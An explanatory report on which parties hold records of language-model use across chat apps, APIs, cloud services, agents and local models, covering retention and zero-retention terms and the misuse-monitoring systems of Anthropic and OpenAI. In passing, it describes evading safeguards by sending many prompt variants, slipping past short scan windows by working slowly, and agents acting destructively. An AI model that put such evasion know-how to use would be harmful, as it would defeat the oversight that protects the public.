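# AI use that usage studies cannot see: API, enterprise, agent and locally run models

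## The routes by which AI models are used, and who holds a record of each

Most published studies of how people use artificial intelligence rely on chat logs from consumer apps, because the companies behind those apps already hold the text and can analyse it. Chat apps are only one way to use a model. Company software sends requests to models without any person typing, automated programs work through long tasks on their own, and a laptop can run a model with no connection to the firm that made it. Each of these routes leaves a different record, held by different parties, and some leave almost no record.

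The models covered here are language models, programs that take in text (the prompt) and produce text in return (the response). The prompt and response together are the content of a request. Everything else recorded about the request, such as the account, the time, the model and the amount of text, is metadata. Providers measure the amount of text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or several characters, and averages about three quarters of an English word, according to Business Standard.

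A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it. Some providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, trained the models they sell. Others, such as the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), also host other firms' models. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own work or builds a product on it.

### Nine routes

The familiar route is the consumer chat app, such as ChatGPT, whose conversations OpenAI keeps. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats stay saved to the account until the user deletes them. OpenAI says a limited number of its staff and contractors may read them to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. This route is the most visible to usage studies because one company holds the text, the account and the history together.

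An enterprise workspace can look the same on the screen, but an employer manages the accounts. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, the organisation's administrator may be able to export, audit and delete prompts, uploaded files and outputs, and may also see sign-in and device data. According to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, owners of an Enterprise workspace can get a time-stamped record of conversations, either directly or through an outside compliance firm. Temporary chats do not appear in a user's own history, but OpenAI says they remain available to eligible Enterprise customers for 30 days, so an employer may still be able to read them.

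The third route is the application programming interface (API), which programs can use without a person at a keyboard. A deployer's program sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, and the provider charges by the token. By default, OpenAI logs API prompts and responses for abuse monitoring, which means automated and sometimes human checks for forbidden use. Some customers have zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, under which the provider does not keep the content after processing the request, with certain exceptions. The deployer can keep its own copy of what it sent.

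Cloud companies also sell access to the same models. AWS offers them through a service called Bedrock. A model's maker delivers its software to AWS, which copies it into accounts the maker cannot enter, so the maker sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. For some models, AWS keeps content to look for abuse, but according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores and processes that content itself and does not pass it to the maker. If Anthropic studied only its own servers' logs, it would miss the people who use its models through Bedrock.

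Other companies build products on an API, such as contract checkers, customer-service bots and coding assistants. The user deals with the product's maker and may not know which model the product uses. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* does not apply to content that OpenAI processes for its API customers, which is governed by the agreement between OpenAI and the customer. Some product makers want to hold the logs themselves. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the payments company Stripe says it wants to use Anthropic's most capable models while keeping conversation logs in its own cloud environment, under its own access rules.

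A gateway passes requests from many customers to many providers, so a developer can switch models without opening a new account each time. OpenRouter, a gateway, stores metadata on every request, including token counts and response times. It does not store prompts or responses unless the customer opts in, with exceptions such as suspected child sexual abuse material. The provider that receives the request has its own retention policy.

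An agent is a model that uses tools to take a series of actions with little or no human input between steps. It may search the web, read files, run code and write to a database, and one instruction can set off dozens of requests. Agents usually reach their model through one of the API routes above, but anything they send to an outside tool falls under that tool operator's retention policy, as OpenAI warns its customers. The deployer tends to hold the fullest record of a run, called its trace. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* lists what one monitoring product saves for the developers who install it: system prompts, input and output messages, tool calls and their results, token use and timing.

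The last two routes depend on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download. A vendor can run a copy on its own servers and sell access to it. To the customer this looks like any other API, but the vendor holds the record, and the model's maker may not be involved. Vendors differ in what they keep. OpenRouter sorts the providers behind its gateway into those that store nothing routinely after processing, those that may keep content only to prevent abuse, and those that keep it for some period and may train on it. One vendor may also apply different rules to different models. On Bedrock, AWS keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models by default but exempts OpenAI's open-weight models.

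The alternative is to run the open-weight model on one's own hardware, or self-host it. Ollama is a popular program for downloading and running models, and Real Python says it can work without an internet connection or outside server. Ollama says it does not see prompts when the model runs locally, though it may collect the app version and the number of requests, according to its *Privacy Policy*. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach the model. Changing one setting opens it to a network, and some owners leave such servers exposed to the internet.

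### One question on three routes

Suppose a clerk at a small building firm wants to know whether a supplier may raise its prices halfway through a contract.

An employee might paste a contract clause into ChatGPT on her personal account. OpenAI then stores the clause, her question and the answer, along with metadata linking them to her account. If she deletes the chat, it disappears from her view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Her employer has no record of the exchange, even though the contract belongs to the employer. If she had used an account that the firm managed, the firm's administrator might have been able to export the whole exchange.

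Suppose instead that she uses a contract-checking website whose maker buys access to a model through an API. Her question goes first to the website's own server, and the maker decides whether to save it under her login. The maker's program then adds instructions written by its engineers, and perhaps passages from the firm's other contracts, and sends the combined text to the provider. The provider runs the model and, on OpenAI's default terms, writes the prompt, the response and the outputs of its automated classifiers into its abuse monitoring logs. It bills the website's maker for the tokens, so its records need not identify the clerk, and her question is mixed in with those of the website's other users.

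On the third route she runs an open-weight model with Ollama on the office computer. The question passes from one program to another on that machine, and the model loads into memory, answers, and by default unloads after five minutes without use. Any chat history or log stays on the computer's disk, where the firm's IT staff could find it. No provider has a record, except perhaps Ollama's count of requests. If she picks one of the larger cloud models that the same program offers, her question goes to Ollama's servers, perhaps without her noticing. Ollama says it neither stores nor logs that content, but she has only its word for this.

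### Who holds what

The table shows the usual arrangement for each route, without any special contract. "Reviewers" are staff or contractors whom a company allows to read flagged content.

| Route | Who holds content | Who holds metadata | Who may read the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat app | Provider | Provider | The user; the provider's authorised staff and contractors |
| Enterprise workspace | Provider, and any archiving firm the employer connects | Provider and employer | The user; the employer's designated administrators; provider staff as the contract allows |
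| API, direct | Provider for a limited time; deployer if it keeps logs | Provider and deployer | Deployer; the provider's reviewers |
| API through a cloud company | Cloud company for some models; deployer if it keeps logs | Cloud company and deployer | Deployer; the cloud company's reviewers in some cases; not the model's maker |
| Third party's product | Product's maker, and the provider behind it | Product's maker and provider | Product's maker; the provider's reviewers |
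| Gateway | Receiving provider, depending on its policy; gateway if the customer opts in | Gateway and provider | Customer; reviewers at whichever company stored it |
| Agent pipeline | Deployer; provider; each outside tool for its own part | The same parties | Deployer's engineers; tool operators for their own part |
| Open-weight model at a vendor | Vendor, depending on its policy | Vendor | Customer; vendor if it stored anything |
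| Open-weight model on private hardware | Owner of the machine, if anyone | Owner; sometimes the software's publisher, as counts | Whoever controls the machine |

### Four meanings of "unobserved"

The term "unobserved" covers four different conditions when applied to all AI use outside consumer apps, and a researcher has quite different options for each.

Sometimes nobody records the content. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode called "none", in which AWS writes no request or response data to durable storage. Running a self-hosted model with its history switched off has much the same effect. Researchers, regulators and courts cannot later recover text that was never recorded. Some record usually remains, however. A provider that keeps no content still has account and billing records, and its customer may be logging the full text.

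In other cases a record exists, but usually no one at the provider reads it. When deployers use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, AWS by default keeps all the traffic for up to 30 days so that automated systems can search it for abuse, and human reviewers may see only what those systems flag. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a proposed system in which OpenAI staff would see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer would hold the storage or the encryption keys and could read the record at any time.

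Much workplace use leaves a readable record that its owner keeps private, such as an employer's workspace archive, a product maker's database or an agent trace. Researchers need the owner's permission to see these records, but a court can compel disclosure without it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on computing systems that keep requests hidden from the company hosting them, recounts how the New York Times lawsuit compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

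Finally, a record may exist without outsiders being able to tell who holds it. Olejnik's *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* points out that smaller platforms may relay a user's text through several services, so the user cannot tell where it goes or who reads it. Even if the record is readable, a researcher would not know whom to ask for it.

A single request can fit more than one of these descriptions. Under a ZDR contract, the provider might keep no record of the clerk's question, but the website maker might store it in a database, and a search service that the website calls in the background might keep part of it.

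### Why counts are not enough

Metadata survives on nearly every route, and counts drawn from it are good for measuring the size and growth of use. A sudden jump in one account's traffic may also point to a stolen key. But counts do not show what a model was used for. A 400-token question about a price clause and a 400-token request for a letter to defraud a pensioner can produce the same line in a billing table.

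OpenRouter has metadata for every request, but to report what its customers use models for, it has to take a small sample of prompts and have a model sort them into categories. For customers who have not agreed to share their text, it stores the categories with no link to an account. These categories are enough to estimate the share of requests that concern programming, for example, but they can't be used to find out whether one person asked a series of questions over several days that seem innocent individually but not together.

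That second kind of question matters most for misuse. Business Standard relays an example from Anthropic of someone sending hundreds of slightly different prompts to find the one that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic also argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. OpenAI makes the same case. Both companies had a reason to stress the danger, because they were announcing new monitoring systems to their customers, and Anthropic was also answering customers who had found its 30-day retention rule hard to work with. But the reasoning holds whatever their motives, because nobody can see a pattern across requests while holding only one of them. To find it, an investigator needs the text and a way to tell which requests came from the same person. In a product built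 on an API, the provider may have the text while only the product's maker knows who sent it.

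## What contracts and retention policies say is kept

The applicable terms limit how long the text of an API request can be kept, so they are the first evidence of what there is to study. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AWS all publish theirs. The terms can change quickly, and some in force in late 2026 reverse what the same companies required in June.

### What providers keep by default

Providers store API traffic to monitor abuse and to maintain what OpenAI calls "application state", the data a feature must retain to work. OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI finds it reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. As application state, OpenAI by default stores responses from its Responses API for at least 30 days, and it keeps stored conversations until the customer deletes them. For audio transcription, it keeps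 neither abuse logs nor application state.

Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. If its classifiers flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *API and data retention* conflicts with the 30-day period, stating that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Deletion within 30 days is more likely to be the default, because the second document refers readers to the company's commercial retention policy for the standard terms, and a zero-retention contract would add little if Anthropic stored nothing anyway.

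Google sells its Gemini models through two services with different retention rules. On the Gemini Developer API, it keeps prompts, any added context and outputs for 55 days under its *Abuse monitoring* policy. On its cloud platform, Google logs prompts to most of its own models only when automated classifiers find something suspicious, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms are exempt from that logging by default. These are presumably the larger customers, so a large company may leave no abuse log with Google.

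Amazon Bedrock has no single rule. AWS sets abuse logging model by model, and for most models it stores nothing for this purpose.

| Service | What the provider keeps by default | How long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Approved reviewers after a flag, a rule Anthropic spells out for its most capable models |
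| Gemini Developer API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days | Authorised Google employees, if flagged |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts only; none for Master Agreement customers | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Authorised Google employees, if flagged; the model makers' automated tools may also search it |
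| Bedrock, most models | Nothing, apart from suspected child abuse images | Not stated | AWS, for those images |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS reviewers, if flagged |

Cloud providers log more when the model is more capable. Google applies its "Advanced AI" terms to every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and to OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, but not to the other OpenAI models it hosts. A study based on these logs would cover the newest models fully but the older, cheaper ones hardly at all.

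Customers may also be keeping records without deciding to. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, Google logs certain Gemini API calls by default, and it does the same for Generate Content API calls in projects created on or after 26 October 2026. These logs are private to the customer's project and separate from Google's abuse logs. The customer can turn them off or share them with Google.

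### Who receives the retained text

Terms that state clearly how long text is kept can still be unclear about who receives it. In June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Bedrock customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. They had no other option, although the data had stayed inside AWS with every earlier model. AWS now labels that setting "legacy" and offers another under which AWS staff do any review and the model's maker receives none of the data.

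Google's and Anthropic's published accounts of data retention on Google Cloud conflict. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing of their prompts and responses with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic says the retained data stays within the cloud provider's environment. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the rules for a scheme that loosens some safeguards for security professionals, favours Google's version, at least for customers in that scheme. It instructs those on Google Cloud to turn on data sharing and name Anthropic as the recipient.

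### Who can get zero data retention

Customers usually have to request ZDR. OpenAI requires prior approval and acceptance of extra conditions, and then lets the customer apply ZDR to its whole organisation or to single projects. It also offers a milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps content out of the abuse logs but leaves all the storage features working. Under ZDR, OpenAI also ignores a program's request to store a response when the request comes through one of the main interfaces.

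Anthropic enables ZDR through its sales staff, and each organisation under an account needs its own approval. The contract covers eligible API features and Claude Code, its programming assistant, when the customer uses it with an API key, but not the chat app on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. A bank could truthfully tell its clients that it has a ZDR contract with Anthropic while Anthropic still stores its staff's conversations in the chat app. Anthropic offers ZDR separately for Claude Code on the Enterprise plan, but only to qualified accounts.

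Google approves ZDR on its Developer API project by project. Once a project is approved, according to Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, Google clears prompts, responses and identifying metadata, such as IP addresses and Google account IDs, before it writes the log entry. Google would still have to bill the project, but an investigator could not work out from the log entry alone who had sent a series of requests. On the cloud platform, customers largely set up ZDR themselves, by avoiding or switching off the features listed in Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

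Bedrock customers choose a retention setting for each Region, one of the geographic areas where AWS runs its services. According to AWS, a Region that the customer has not configured uses each model's default. If the customer has chosen no retention and calls a model that requires retention, AWS blocks the request. Programmers can also add an instruction not to store a given response, but AWS warns that some models may still retain the data for safety review, in which case the customer cannot retrieve it.

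### What ZDR covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's computers still have to process the text to respond, and safety systems may check it during processing. OpenAI says its existing safeguards for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually. If a check misses something, the provider normally has no stored text to review later.

Traces of the text may briefly outlast the request. To answer repeated prompts faster, providers save intermediate numbers that the model computed from an earlier prompt. OpenAI may keep these numbers, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. Google has a similar cache and, for some models, writes it to disk by default, though customers whose policies forbid any storage can turn this off. These caches matter little for research on usage because they are short-lived and no provider describes its reviewers as reading them.

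Providers can still keep most metadata under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from the customer content that its ZDR terms cover. Anthropic says it may keep productivity data, such as usage statistics, from ZDR customers who leave metrics logging on in Claude Code.

### Where zero is not zero

OpenAI's clearest exception concerns images of child sexual abuse. It scans images and files when customers submit them, and if a classifier detects possible abuse material, it keeps the image for manual review even under ZDR. OpenAI says the law requires it to report apparent material of this kind. On Bedrock, AWS may similarly block the request, store and review the flagged image, and file a report with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority. As written, OpenAI's exception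 is for images, so a ZDR customer's request for a text to groom a child would not trigger it.

Anthropic's ZDR terms let it keep much more than OpenAI's do. If its automated safety systems flag a chat or session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. For example, if a ZDR customer asks for help writing malware and a classifier flags the request, Anthropic may keep the exchange, while OpenAI ordinarily would not.

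Under a clause headed Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) on chosen models from a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which makes the clause less useful for investigating the customer itself. It works better when the suspect is a user of an innocent company's service.

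Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention agreements, unless it has expressly exempted them.

ZDR also does not cover some features that cannot work without storage. OpenAI keeps uploaded files, stored conversations and batches, which are large jobs that run in bulk, until someone deletes them. Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days and files until they expire or the customer deletes them. When a model runs code on Anthropic's servers, the company may hold data from that workspace for up to 30 days. An engineer at a ZDR customer can use any of these features without getting an error message. Anthropic describes this as a choice to step outside the arrangement for that data, but it automatically blocks most ineligible features for customers who handle American health records under a different arrangement.

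This affects agents more than simple requests. If a customer has Anthropic run its agents, Anthropic stores the session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Customers can also run agents on their own machines. Anthropic's tools for giving a model access to a command line, a web browser or a memory file also run there and remain within ZDR. Google stores prompts and session data from its Deep Research agent for seven days unless the customer deletes them sooner, and customers cannot turn this storage off.

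The ZDR promise does not cover data sent to another company's tool. Anthropic notes that when a model fetches a web page for a ZDR customer, the site's publisher might keep a record of the address and the request. Data handled by the provider's own add-ons can also fall outside the promise. When a developer on Google's Developer API lets the model use Google Search, Google stores the prompt, context and output for 30 days and says this cannot be turned off. On its cloud platform, Google keeps the equivalent record for up to three days and says it contains search queries and context that Google does not associate with any customer.

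### Between the end user and the provider

Most people whose text passes through an API never see these terms. Suppose a law firm buys a document-review product that runs on OpenAI's API. The firm has a contract with the product's maker, and the maker has one with OpenAI. A lawyer at the firm uploads a draft merger agreement and asks which clauses would let the buyer withdraw.

If the maker is on default terms, OpenAI may keep the agreement and the answer in its abuse logs for up to 30 days. If the maker has zero data retention (ZDR) and sends the agreement as text in an ordinary request, OpenAI keeps neither after it replies. If the maker uploads the agreement as a file so that its program can search it later, OpenAI keeps the file until someone deletes it, even under ZDR. ZDR approval applies to individual projects, so the maker could use it for one law firm and keep another on default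 terms within the same product.

The firm can't check any of this because it has no OpenAI account or settings page to look at. Its contract with the maker could require ZDR, and OpenAI could still be storing its files. If the maker moved to another provider or to Bedrock, different defaults would apply, and the lawyers might not notice.

OpenAI also makes customers with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, such as the maker in the example, responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. If one of the maker's users drafted fraudulent invoices over several weeks, OpenAI would have no stored text in which to find the pattern, and the maker would have some only if it had chosen to keep logs. OpenAI's published conditions don't say that the maker must keep a record of its users' prompts.

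An end customer can also deal directly with the model provider, which can then set conditions for the customer. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, lets business customers use Anthropic's models and, under its *Cyber Safeguards*, helps them apply to Anthropic's programme for security work. The resulting agreement is between Anthropic and the customer's organisation, and Cursor takes on no obligations under it.

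### Retention as the price of cyber access

One such condition is that the customer accepts retention. Anthropic's recent models refuse some requests that a security professional might have good reason to make, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes these blocks for people and organisations whose identity Anthropic has checked. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, stated that ZDR organisations were "not currently eligible". Under the slightly looser rule in force since October 2026, Anthropic requires data retention of everyone enrolled, but an organisation that already has an exemption for the Claude Fable or Mythos models may use the programme under ZDR for its own internal work.

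Anthropic is stricter with companies that sell security products. It can approve a product, with retention on, if the product's customers cannot steer the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can write their own prompts.

Google Cloud also ties logging to cyber access. It logs all traffic for recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models when a customer has enabled them for Anthropic's cyber programme, but those terms don't cover other use of the same models. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment for the version of its own Gemini 4 Argon model with relaxed cyber limits, though customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from human review.

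OpenAI's position is less clear. Joining its programmes for vetted security teams, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, does not give a customer ZDR. OpenAI calls Trusted Access and ZDR "separate" and lists ZDR among the things Daybreak does not grant, but neither statement makes clear whether a customer that already has ZDR may join. Both programmes are closed to customer-facing products.

Under these conditions, some of the riskiest permitted use is also some of the best recorded, at least inside the companies. But the records describe people who agreed to identify themselves. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Someone planning a break-in has little reason to apply. They would more likely try to get past the ordinary safeguards, using an account on default terms or a product whose maker has ZDR.

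### What the terms leave open

Contracts and retention policies are evidence of what companies have promised. An outsider can test those promises only indirectly, for instance by planting a recognisable prompt and watching whether anybody later acts on it. Companies may also keep data for less time than their policies allow, since a policy that allows storage for "up to" 30 days is consistent with deletion after a day.

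A bigger gap for anyone studying usage is that these documents don't state how widely the terms apply. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, which is entirely about ZDR, does not give the number of customers who have it or their share of API traffic, and neither do the retention policies of Anthropic, Google and AWS. A reader can learn which features ZDR excludes, but not whether it covers a small share of API traffic or most of it.

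The API text that providers don't keep probably differs from the text they do, because customers have to apply for zero data retention (ZDR) and providers choose whom to approve. OpenAI says the organisations it is working with on ZDR hold financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research. A provider that studied only the API text it had kept would probably undercount the use of AI in banks, hospitals and research laboratories, and collecting more of the same logs would not correct the error.

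## Monitoring data that the provider's staff cannot read

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) to most customers of its most capable models because it wanted to look for misuse across many requests. By late November Anthropic and OpenAI were both testing systems in which software checks the text for misuse and the provider's employees never see it. Most of the public information about how such monitoring works comes from the dispute during those months.

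### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June and applied to "Mythos-class" models, Anthropic's name for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and any later model of similar ability. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nothing changed for consumers or for businesses on ordinary terms, whose text Anthropic already stored. The change affected organisations with ZDR contracts. These organisations could switch on 30-day retention for one workspace, a subdivision of their account, and keep ZDR everywhere else. If they left retention off, Anthropic's servers rejected their requests to the new models.

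Anthropic allowed only a small group of approved reviewers on its staff to read the text, and only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it. A log that reviewers could not alter recorded each access.

*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, by Bloomberg's Rachel Metz, quotes a report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also warned in the report that the rule posed a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules.

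InfoQ collected reactions from customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value was being a neutral party between companies and model makers. Letting Anthropic hold the text meant amending contracts, adding Anthropic to the list of firms that process customers' data, and reviewing the legal basis for each use. Farris also pointed out that US authorities could demand the stored data from an American company, which worried Europeans. A German user called the rule a "deal breaker". A user with health data had the legally required agreement with AWS but did not know whether Anthropic would sign one.

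A few online comments can't show how many customers stayed away. But Anthropic later conceded that many companies, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that required data retention, and the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

The first trial of the rule was short. On 12 June, after Bedrock customers had had access for three days, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US government export control directive. By September Anthropic was again offering Fable 5 to businesses, and the objections to retention remained.

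### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI drew the same contrast, remarking that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content.

A pharmaceutical company with a ZDR contract might have chemists who ask an OpenAI model about toxic compounds. OpenAI's existing checks examine each request as it arrives. Under Private Safety Processing, the prompts and responses then stay on infrastructure the company controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, the company receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only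 the type of activity and its severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The company investigates with its own records and can send some of them to OpenAI to appeal.

The promise covers only human access, because the software still has to process readable text. If OpenAI encrypts the stored text with the customer's keys, the customer must let OpenAI's software use those keys. OpenAI did not explain in its August post how that access works, how far back the software searches or how often it runs. It promised to publish a technical white paper in September.

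The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had also left open how it would handle false positives. This is a serious omission for the pharmaceutical company, because OpenAI might see only a biological category and a high severity, which would fit a chemist's legitimate work as well as a weapons project. To show that its work was legitimate, the company might have to give OpenAI the text it wanted to keep private.

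### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security pointed out in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) that these customers were large buyers who had chosen to take part, so their views are a poor guide to what smaller customers want.

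Until EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. AWS set 31 December 2026 as the end date for this concession on Bedrock. For several months, Anthropic therefore did not have the stored text from these customers that it had called necessary in June. It may have judged them low risk. The concession also made it easier to sell to them while OpenAI was still offering ZDR.

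The public beta opened on 23 November. A request under EFS goes through these steps:

1. The customer's program sends a request to Claude, and Anthropic's existing real-time checks examine it.
2. The system writes the prompt and response to storage in the customer's own cloud account, under encryption keys that the customer controls. It then deletes its temporary copies.
3. Anthropic's software scans the stored records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
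4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect it from storage or through an API.
5. Anthropic also receives an alert, without the underlying text. The customer decides how to respond.

A Safety Case lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). The customer's team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can review the conversations.

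Customers must still keep the text for 30 days, and they now pay to store it. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the extra storage fees would be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

Metz also reports that the software will do "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. In September, Anthropic had mentioned a "rolling window" without giving its length. If the software compares only 15 minutes of traffic at a time, an attacker can evade it by working slowly.

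| | Anthropic's June rule | EFS, public beta | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | Provider; eligible customers can use their own | Customer | Customer |
| What the software scans | 30 days of stored text | Stored text, in "occasional 15-minute scans" | Related requests, over an unstated period |
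| What the provider's staff see | Flagged text | An alert and metadata | Category and severity of the alert |
| Who investigates | Provider's approved reviewers | Customer | Customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement |

### Can customers read their own records?

*Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, attributes two claims about the limits of EFS to Anthropic's product documentation.

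According to Exame, customers cannot directly read the safety records in their own storage, which may include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, because the records are in a protected format. The customer's control of the keys would therefore let it cut off access to the records but not read them. Exame gives no reason for the format. Anthropic may want to prevent customers from copying the model's reasoning, or to prevent an intruder inside the customer's network from reading the archive.

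This is hard to reconcile with Abdullahi's statement that the customer's team reviews flagged transcripts. Both could be right if the team uses the identifiers in a Safety Case to look up conversations in a separate log that it keeps. A customer without such a log would learn that, say, transcript 4,182 looked like an attempted cyberattack, but could not read it. The customers whom Anthropic quoted in September spoke of custody and control, and none claimed to be able to read the safety records. Exame's report is therefore plausible, but it is a single press account.

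The other claim is better supported. Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests made through the Messages API, the standard interface for sending a prompt to Claude, but not uploaded files, batch results or sessions in Anthropic's hosted agent service. Anthropic's terms for ordinary ZDR, which predate the beta, exclude the same three features. The Messages API is one endpoint, but it serves many kinds of use because many products and agents reach Claude through it. The exclusion of hosted agents matters most, because one of Anthropic's stated reasons for monitoring was agents acting destructively on their own.

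### Private Inference

Under both systems, the provider's computers still handle readable text while the model answers. OpenAI's next step, Private Inference, would hide the text at that stage too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a test with selected customers on 25 November. According to the Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), Private Inference uses confidential computing, as Apple does for Siri requests handled in the cloud. According to the same report, Private Safety Processing began rolling out to a small group of companies in September.

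Confidential computing relies on processors that keep a program's memory encrypted, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Before sending any data, the customer's software asks the chip for a signed statement identifying the program it is running, a step called remote attestation. If the statement matches the expected program, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only that program can decrypt it, then sends it. The program runs the model and encrypts the answer before returning it.

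That is the general method. OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design of its own system, the names of the customers testing it, a launch date or a price, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The customer still has to trust several parties. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. Of these, monitoring matters most for misuse research. A scanner can examine text only inside the protected program, and it has to send some signal out, so privacy depends on how much that signal contains. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because each new version of the program starts out unchecked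 by customers.

### What many requests show that one does not

These designs depend on the claim that many requests together reveal what single requests do not. A small calculation shows how strong that claim can be, though its numbers are assumptions because neither company gives detection rates in its announcements.

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker. Suppose also that an attacker is 1.5 times likelier than an ordinary user to send a certain kind of request, such as a question about finding unpatched servers on a network. One such request is very weak evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, says to start with the odds of 1 to 99,999 and multiply by 1.5 for each request. After *n* independent requests:

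odds = 1.5ⁿ ÷ 99,999, and probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

| Requests of this kind from one account | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the account is an attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 66% |
| 40 | 11 million | 99% |

After 20 requests, an investigator who opened every such account would find about 30 innocent customers for each attacker. After 30 requests, about one account in three would belong to an innocent customer. A system that discards each request and its score could never do better than the first row of the table.

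The length of the window matters a great deal. If an attacker sends one such request a day, a 30-day store holds 30 of them and gives 66%, while a seven-day store holds seven and gives about 0.02%. If the attacker sends one every three days, the 30-day store holds only ten and gives 0.06%. Help Net Security observed that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" but never said the period had to be 30 days.

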